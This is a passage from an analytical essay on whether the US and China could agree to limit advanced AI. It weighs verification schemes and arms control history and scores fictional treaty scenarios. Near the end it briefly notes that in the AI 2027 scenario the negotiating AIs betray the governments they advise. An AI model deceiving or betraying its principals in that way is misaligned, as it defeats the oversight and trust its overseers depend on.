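But 16 H100s fit in two standard servers, so a slightly bigger illegal cluster could fit in an office. The coalition would have to rely on sales records and informants to find such clusters, and some would probably go undetected.

The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods that would let someone train a dangerous model on far fewer chips. The ban is meant to avoid the weakness of SALT I, which limited missile launchers but not warheads. But a research ban is much harder to check than a count of missile silos, because people can work out ideas on paper. Governments would have to rely on laws, interviews and intelligence to discover who was working on what. *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach and requires companies to publish their research.

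Countries would reach the full terms in stages, which makes the plan easier to start, but the order of the stages could be as divisive as it was in the talks on the Baruch Plan. If countries began by declaring their chips, each would learn the size of its rival's stock before either had stopped training. If they stopped training first, each would have to trust the other until inspectors arrived.

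Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft goes much further than official diplomacy. It would require the American and Chinese governments to inspect server rooms and forbid lines of research, but they have not yet told the public what should trigger a warning message.

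### Auditors inside AI companies

In August 2026, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, proposed relying on auditors inside AI companies. Auditors could make up for some of the limits of chip tracking. An auditor who can question engineers and read research plans may notice a dangerous project before it uses much computing power. Auditors could also start work without waiting for new monitoring equipment.

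Deciding who the auditors would work for is difficult. Chinese auditors inside an American laboratory, or American auditors inside a Chinese one, could learn methods the company wants to keep from its rivals. Auditors chosen by each country's own government would protect those secrets, but the rival government would have to trust their reports. Domestic auditors may be able to do the detailed work while foreign ones check samples. This would still depend on honest access to people and documents, and a covert project would try to hide its staff and records.

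Auditors would also have to keep up with the science. The Acheson-Lilienthal report raised the same concern about atomic inspectors. AI changes faster than nuclear physics did, and the people best qualified to audit a leading laboratory mostly work for its competitors.

### Starting with technical exchange

Some specialists would start with a much smaller step. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on an October discussion of the subject at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. Kyle Chan, a fellow there, suggested in remarks quoted by EconoTimes that the two countries could start by exchanging limited technical information without revealing sensitive details. He warned that distrust between the governments could delay even this.

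The best historical precedent for this approach is the 1963 test ban, which followed years of technical talks about which explosions each side could detect. Similar talks between American and Chinese scientists might show which limits on AI would be easy to check.

Technical exchange could be risky. A test of whether a model can help design a weapon shows the other side what to ask a model for, and a government that explains how it detects cheating makes cheating easier to hide. Methods for measuring a model's reliability would be safer to share. Technical exchange also does little by itself to slow a race, and governments could use it to look cautious without changing their behavior.

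### Opposition in Washington

The Trump administration supports the dialogue but does not want it to lead to international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Stan notes that the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

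The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group long sceptical of arms control, opposes it for AI. Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention gives sceptics a serious argument. Software is easier to copy and conceal than anthrax, and the advantage from cheating could be larger. This is a strong objection to relying on promises like those made in Lima and Shenzhen to restrain a determined government. It is weaker against a treaty that controls large data centres, because they are hard to hide. It also does not show that an uncontrolled race would be safer for the country in the lead.

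Kratsios, by contrast, rejects international control on principle, so better inspection would not answer his objection. American policy would have to change before either draft could become a proposal between states.

### Chinese positions

Chinese leaders speak more warmly about cooperation, but they have not publicly offered to accept limits on training or foreign inspectors. According to the Chinese account of the September talks, Xi said the two countries should each develop their own strengths rather than guard against each other. Beijing had made much the same complaint in Geneva two years earlier, and an American official would take it as a request to relax the chip controls. Any deal to limit AI may therefore also have to include access to chips, which Washington restricted further in November.

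Outside official statements, Chinese writers are less diplomatic. Asia Times (2026) surveyed state media and commentators before the September summit and found many who said Washington had asked for talks because it feared falling behind. They cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. The prevailing view was that further American restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

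Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that China was "probably many years behind" and was ordering few of the chips that Washington still allowed it to buy because it wanted to build its own. Both accounts may contain some bravado for audiences at home, but they bear directly on the prospects for a treaty. In *AI 2040*, Beijing agrees to joint controls because it believes it is losing the race, whereas the Chinese commentators in Asia Times thought the Americans were the worried side.

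## What preceded real agreements, and what the imagined ones contain

Accounts of arms control often attribute agreements to a frightening crisis, equality between the rivals or a determined leader. Testing these claims requires comparing the agreements with each other and with the failures. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a relevant case because it limited a weapon that the great powers were racing to build. On 12 November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference by proposing that the naval powers stop building battleships and scrap many they already had. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty 12 weeks later.

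Each time in the table runs from the starting point that best fits the case.

| Agreement | Time to signature | Time to entry into force | Scope | Verification | Parity | Recent crisis | Earlier drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 12 weeks | 1 year 9 months | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and newspapers | Fixed ratio, with Japan at 60% | No | None public |
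| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 3 years 4 months | 6 years | Use of gas and germs in war | None | No | No | Failed treaty of 1922 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Never signed | Never | All atomic weapons and dangerous plants | International management and inspection | No, American monopoly | Hiroshima, 10 months before | American report of March 1946 |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 1 year 7 months | 3 years 2 months | Weapons on one continent | Inspection | No weapons there to compare | No | American plan of 1948 |
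| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 8 years 3 months | 8 years 5 months | Tests above ground, in space and under water | National technical means | No, American lead | Cuba, 9 months before | Western draft of 1962 |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 6 years 4 months | 7 years 1 month | Weapons of mass destruction in space | National technical means | Close race in space | No | UN resolution of 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | about 9 years 9 months | about 11 years 5 months | Spread of nuclear weapons | Inspection of civilian plants | No | China's first test, 1964 | UN resolution of 1961, drafts of 1965 |
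| SALT I, 1972 | 5 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months | Missile launchers and defences | National technical means | Yes | No | Freeze proposal of 1964 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | about 4 years | about 7 years | Germ and toxin weapons | None | No, one side had stopped | No | Geneva Protocol |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 years 1 month | 6 years 6 months | One class of missile | Inspection | Yes, overall | War scare, 4 years before | Rejected compromise of 1982 |
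| Presidential initiatives, 1991 | Unsigned, 8 days between announcements | Not legally binding | Tactical nuclear weapons | None | Yes | Moscow coup attempt, 5 weeks before | Gorbachev's earlier proposals |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 12 years 10 months | 17 years 1 month | All chemical weapons | Inspection | Both superpowers had stockpiles | Gulf War, 2 years before | Drafts from 1933 onwards |

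With eleven successes and only one failure to compare, almost any feature the successes share would look necessary. Other failed efforts help to correct this, including the interwar talks on armies and air forces, the missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons.

### Crises with and without treaties

Only three of the eleven agreements came within about two years of a crisis. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* calls the Cuban missile crisis the first impetus for true nuclear arms control. This overstates the crisis's role, since governments had been negotiating about nuclear tests for years and had nearly agreed on a treaty in 1960.

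Of the four Cold War crises considered here, only the Cuban missile crisis led to an arms agreement between the superpowers within a year. The Korean War began in June 1950 and soon had American and Chinese soldiers fighting each other, but the superpowers responded by rearming. The armistice of 1953 restricted the weapons that each side could bring into Korea, with inspectors at certain ports, but did not limit the superpowers' own arsenals. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union ended the informal moratorium on nuclear testing. After the war scare of 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks.

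A crisis is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. In 1963 and 1991 it helped governments that already had a proposal and could leave out the hardest part. Frightened governments without those advantages have usually built more weapons.

### Parity, scope and the demand that someone drops

Parity matters less than many accounts suggest. The United States was well ahead in missiles when it signed the test ban and the Outer Space Treaty, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty explicitly gave five countries a status it denied to everyone else. Rough equality did precede SALT I and the INF Treaty, so it seems to matter most when rivals limit their own main weapons. Even then, the weaker side may accept a lower limit. Japan agreed to 60% of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States, probably because it would have fallen further behind in an unrestricted race.

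All of the agreements left something important unregulated. The Washington treaty, for instance, did not cap the number of cruisers, and the competition shifted to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention covered its subject most thoroughly and took longest to sign. No government in the table signed a treaty covering an entire military competition, though talks on narrow subjects could also fail, as those on anti-satellite weapons did.

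In six cases, talks advanced after a government gave up a demand or set it aside. Negotiators left underground explosions out of the test ban, and Moscow stopped linking space to American foreign bases. Washington abandoned its plan for a shared NATO fleet. In SALT I the two governments settled for a permanent limit on defences and a temporary one on missiles. Moscow agreed to treat germ weapons separately from chemical ones, and Gorbachev stopped linking the INF Treaty to missile defence. The parties mostly settled their main quarrel by removing a subject from the talks, which is a more useful finding than that they settled it, since that is true of almost any agreement by definition.

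### Leaders and their reasons

A treaty also requires willing leaders, almost by definition, but willing leaders have often failed to get one. Eisenhower wanted a halt to nuclear testing, and Carter made a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons official policy in 1978, but neither got a treaty. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that analysts should ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement.

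Their reasons need not match. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that Nixon's government pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) adds that Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. This fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty especially well. It also suggests that the United States and China might limit AI partly to keep it from everyone else, a motive the AI scenarios mostly neglect. *AI 2040* comes closest to this, since other countries join the deal as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

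Domestic support has mattered more after signature than before it. The US Senate never approved SALT II, and the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol 50 years after signing it. Support from the armed forces mattered earlier. The Joint Chiefs resisted the Antarctic Treaty and the test ban, and the treaties went ahead because presidents overruled the Chiefs or met some of their conditions.

Four of the eleven agreements relied on inspectors to monitor compliance, four relied on each government's own intelligence, and three had no monitoring. Governments will evidently sign agreements they cannot check, but two of these were later broken, the Geneva Protocol by Italy and the Biological Weapons Convention by the Soviet Union. Governments have also broken agreements that they could monitor, but monitoring can reveal a violation sooner. American satellites found the illegal Soviet radar at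 Krasnoyarsk during its construction, while the Soviet germ programme lasted two decades before Moscow admitted it.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments spend so much on weapons when an agreed limit could preserve the balance of power and save both sides money. They argue that agreements are rare because inspections that could prove a government's compliance would also reveal other information to its rival. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a government can let its rival check that it is complying.

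Their model has two states, A and B. In each round, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing, attacks, or builds up its own forces. B decides whether to admit A's inspectors. B can also secretly spend *k* for a chance, λ, of acquiring a new weapon that round. If B tries and fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B has admitted inspectors.

An agreement without inspectors can work if

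δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under punishment. The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts the next round. The left side is the reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance that A learns of the cheating, either because A detects it or because B succeeds and reveals the weapon. The right side is B's temptation to cheat.

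If λ is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, and we ignore the discount, the temptation is 4. If A detects 20% of failed attempts, the left side is 2.8 and B will cheat, but at 80% the left side is 8.2 and B will comply. In this example, A needs to detect at least a third of failed attempts for B to comply.

Inspectors can raise the detection rate as high as A likes. But if they also learn where B is weak, A may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. B can foresee this and will refuse to admit the inspectors. An agreement therefore requires enough openness for A to trust B, but not so much that B can't trust A. When no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.

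In the model, if inspectors could learn whether B was complying and nothing else, some agreement would always be possible, however decisive the weapon and however fast B could build it. This is because A would discover any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Applied to AI, the model implies that the prospect of a decisive advantage would not by itself rule out a treaty.

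However, one of the model's assumptions fits AI badly. In the model, arming is purely a cost, but a company that trains a better AI system can sell it. The cost *k* might then be negative, which would increase the temptation to cheat. A deal would also save less, because both countries would lose useful products. A shared belief that superintelligence could kill everyone would have the opposite effect, because avoiding the race would then be worth far more than the money saved.

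### The evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three very different cases, of which Iraq after 1990 is the clearest. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and protecting him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the government. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

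The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided the trade-off. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so governments could rely on spies and newspapers to monitor them. Aircraft factories and army reservists were much harder to classify, and limits on them would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections because it did not want France to find out that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. France might then have doubted that Britain could keep its promise to defend it against Germany.

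The study compares similar Cold War negotiations that ended differently. The proposed freeze of 1964 failed when Washington wanted inspections, while SALT I succeeded once satellites had improved. The first INF talks failed, but the second produced a treaty after both governments concluded that more limited inspections were safe.

This is good evidence that officials worried about the trade-off and that it blocked some agreements, but weaker evidence about how often it was decisive. The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause that much spending. In the INF case, the Soviet assessment of inspections changed under Gorbachev, whose political allies decided that the generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. A new leader and an acceptable form of monitoring arrived together, so it is unclear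 from this case which mattered more.

### One factory gate

The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but let the factory keep making the SS-25, which had nearly the same first stage. A satellite could photograph a railway wagon leaving the factory but not the missile inside it.

Opening every canister would have shown American inspectors which missile it held, but also the design of a weapon that the Soviet Union could lawfully keep. American officials had similar worries about Soviet inspectors in American factories. American engineers therefore developed an X-ray sensor for the gate that measured only part of the second stage, where the two missiles differed. Soviet officials remained wary and later complained that the images covered several centimetres more than the two sides had agreed.

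In the model's terms, the sensor raised the chance of detecting a banned missile while giving the Americans almost nothing that would help them in a war. It did not have to catch every violation, and both governments knew the Soviet Union could still hide some missiles elsewhere.

Anyone monitoring AI faces the same choice. In *AI 2027*, the Americans ask for the weights of a Chinese model, which is like asking to open the canister, and China refuses. The proposal to sample network records and rerun some of the work on isolated computers is closer to the sensor at the gate. But the negotiators at Votkinsk knew which measurement would prove a violation. AI inspectors can check whether a training run exceeds the permitted size, but they have no equally clear measure of whether the resulting model is dangerous.

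### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how the technology affects the trade-off. They ask how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, based on what it looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. They also ask how widely armies and industry use it, since inspecting something used everywhere may reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty.

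They looked at every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in modern times, 24 in all, and divided some by period to make 29 cases. For each case, they coded both qualities and examined any attempts to control the technology.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few obstacles |
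| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspection |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with no inspectors or restricted access |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, later satellites | Almost none |

They call the last group a "dead zone". Space technology moved into it during the 1970s. By then armies and businesses were using satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in three rounds between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. The Reagan administration concluded that inspections might distinguish the uses but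 would reveal too much. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in this group, and it has no inspectors.

Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched both from the same sites with the same boosters, but by the early 1970s its missiles sat in silos and its space rockets looked quite different. Vaynman and Volpe therefore credit SALT I partly to this change, while Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites, and both probably helped.

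The comparison covers far more technologies than most studies of arms control, but only two cases are in the most favourable group, and the authors classified each case by their own judgment. They predict that controls on military AI will fail because inspectors could distinguish a military system from a civilian one only by examining its inner workings, and governments will refuse to allow this because AI will be part of so many other systems.

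This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans only military AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly expects severe political difficulties in regulating AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The objection does not apply in the same way to *AI 2040*, which limits the most capable models whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would no longer have had to tell lorries from military vehicles, but the economy would have lost its lorries. An AI treaty of this kind would reduce the problem of telling military AI from civilian AI but would also cause economic loss.

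### Scoring the imagined treaties

A condition in a story is earned if earlier events would plausibly bring it about, and stipulated if the author simply declares it.

| Imagined treaty | Earned | Stipulated | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi Accords, 2040 | A crisis, better-informed governments | Rivals who no longer expect to win | Monitoring, earlier drafts, opposition |
| David Wood's rules on AGI, 2034 | Several crises, published principles, an existing monitoring system | A growing club of willing democracies | China, parity, any main quarrel |
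| *AI 2027*, race ending | Armed rivals with reason to avoid war, monitored chip replacement | Governments' trust in the new AI | Any check on its goals |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Failed talks, a way around the inspection dispute, voters' approval | AIs that can design self-enforcing terms | Ratification, consent of the armed forces |
| *AI 2040* | Public alarm, China's motive, detailed monitoring | American willingness and support | A procedure for disputes, protection from a later president |

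*Core Central* does not fit the table because it describes no bargain between rivals. The two contest treaties rely mostly on crises, the precursor to agreement that the historical record supports least. Wagner's one-day war makes new talks believable, but the Delhi Accords then take control of laboratories, chip factories and even economic growth within two years. The contest asked only for a coherent and hopeful world, so these gaps weaken the treaties as models for policy more than they weaken the stories.

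In *AI 2027*, the negotiations that fail are more realistic than the two that succeed. Washington's confidence in its lead and China's refusal to expose its model have close parallels in 1946. In the slowdown ending, the treaty avoids the inspection dispute, much as the test ban left out underground explosions. The treaty in the race ending deliberately lacks a check, because it is meant to fail.

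*AI 2040* justifies its assumptions about monitoring and China's reasons to sign better than the other scenarios do, but it openly stipulates American goodwill. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy needs. His objection is fair with respect to the United States. The scenario tests whether a willing America could get a deal, but explains much less about how America would become willing. Trustworthy AI forecasters persuade voters and politicians to support ambitious policies later in the story, too late to explain the 2029 decision.

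*AI 2040* also sets an ambitious timetable. The four historical agreements with inspectors took between 19 months and almost 13 years to be signed. The fastest covered research stations in Antarctica, while the three that opened valuable industrial or military sites each took at least six years. A halt to AI training within two years would be easier to believe if each government could at first confirm it from outside, by monitoring the power use of large data centres, and inspectors came later.

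### What might make AI faster

*AI 2040* relies on the small number of chipmakers and the size of the data centres. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to monitor, either by tracking the hardware or by building controls into it. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 blog post, proposes capping the gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. It argues that these data centres are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants because satellites can detect the buildings and their heat.

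A cap like this resembles SALT I because it counts something large that a rival can photograph, so it is the proposal that best fits the record of quick agreements. It would also share SALT I's weakness, because companies could train better models in the data centres they already had. General Groves put too much faith in American control of the world's uranium. Chip factories are harder to replace than uranium mines, but estimates that a few suppliers control almost everything may similarly overstate those suppliers' control.

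Governments would also have a draft to start from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers a complete text, and acknowledges that its plan would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A draft saves time once governments have accepted such drawbacks, but it does little to persuade them to. The comprehensive test ban, for example, has had a finished text since 1996 and is still not in force.

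AI might speed up the negotiations themselves. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with American national security leaders and other experts to examine how AI could change relations between states. It lists improved diplomacy among the possible effects and leaves open when AI will surpass people at negotiation tactics. A capable system could look for terms that both sides had missed or test many inspection designs. Such a system might also have cleared up the confusion in 1962 over how many inspections Arthur Dean had offered.

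Slow drafting was rarely the main cause of delay, however. In July 1963 negotiators finished the test ban in ten days, after their governments had disagreed for years about inspectors. Each side would also need to trust the AI that advised it. In *AI 2027*, the AIs negotiate very efficiently, but both betray their governments in the race ending, and the Chinese one does so in the slowdown ending.

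### What might make it slower

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most direct case against any such treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that inspectors would have nothing useful to count, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no visible change in anyone's stock of weapons. They also expect China to cheat while American courts force American companies to obey.

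If Coe and Vaynman are right, an intention to cheat would not rule out a treaty as long as the other side could detect cheating in time. The argument about counting is therefore more serious. It is stronger against rules on how people use AI than against limits on large data centres. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to restrict China's access to chips, which assumes governments can control chips fairly well.

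Recent cases show that current chip controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. One advantage of a treaty over these controls is that China's government, as a party, would have to account for the country's chips, though inspectors would still have to find any it chose to hide.

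Rapid change is a more serious problem. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the present bottlenecks in chip supply have a half-life of five to ten years. SALT I took more than five years to reach signature and the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost ten, so an AI treaty that took as long might be signed after these bottlenecks, the best means of enforcement, had weakened. AI could also upset the military balance on which a treaty depended. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030. Within a decade, navies might be able to find the submarines that now guarantee each side's ability to retaliate.

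The private companies that develop AI will resist limits on their business and guard their methods, as chemical companies did when they pressed for protection of their trade secrets in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites than at military ones, because inspectors would find fewer state secrets there. An ordinary commercial data centre may therefore be one of the easier places to admit a foreign inspector. This advantage shrinks as armed forces and intelligence agencies run their own work on the same machines.

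Finally, AI may not give a warning that everyone interprets the same way. After Hiroshima, it was clear what an atomic bomb could do, and even that did not produce a treaty. Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues described great uncertainty about AI, and one said that officials lacked a "visceral" belief in it more than they lacked information.

One real event resembles the alarms in *AI 2040*. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In June the US Commerce Department told the company to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. By September the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, though neither government publicly attributed the agreement to Mythos. So far, the response has resembled the 1963 hotline more than the test ban.
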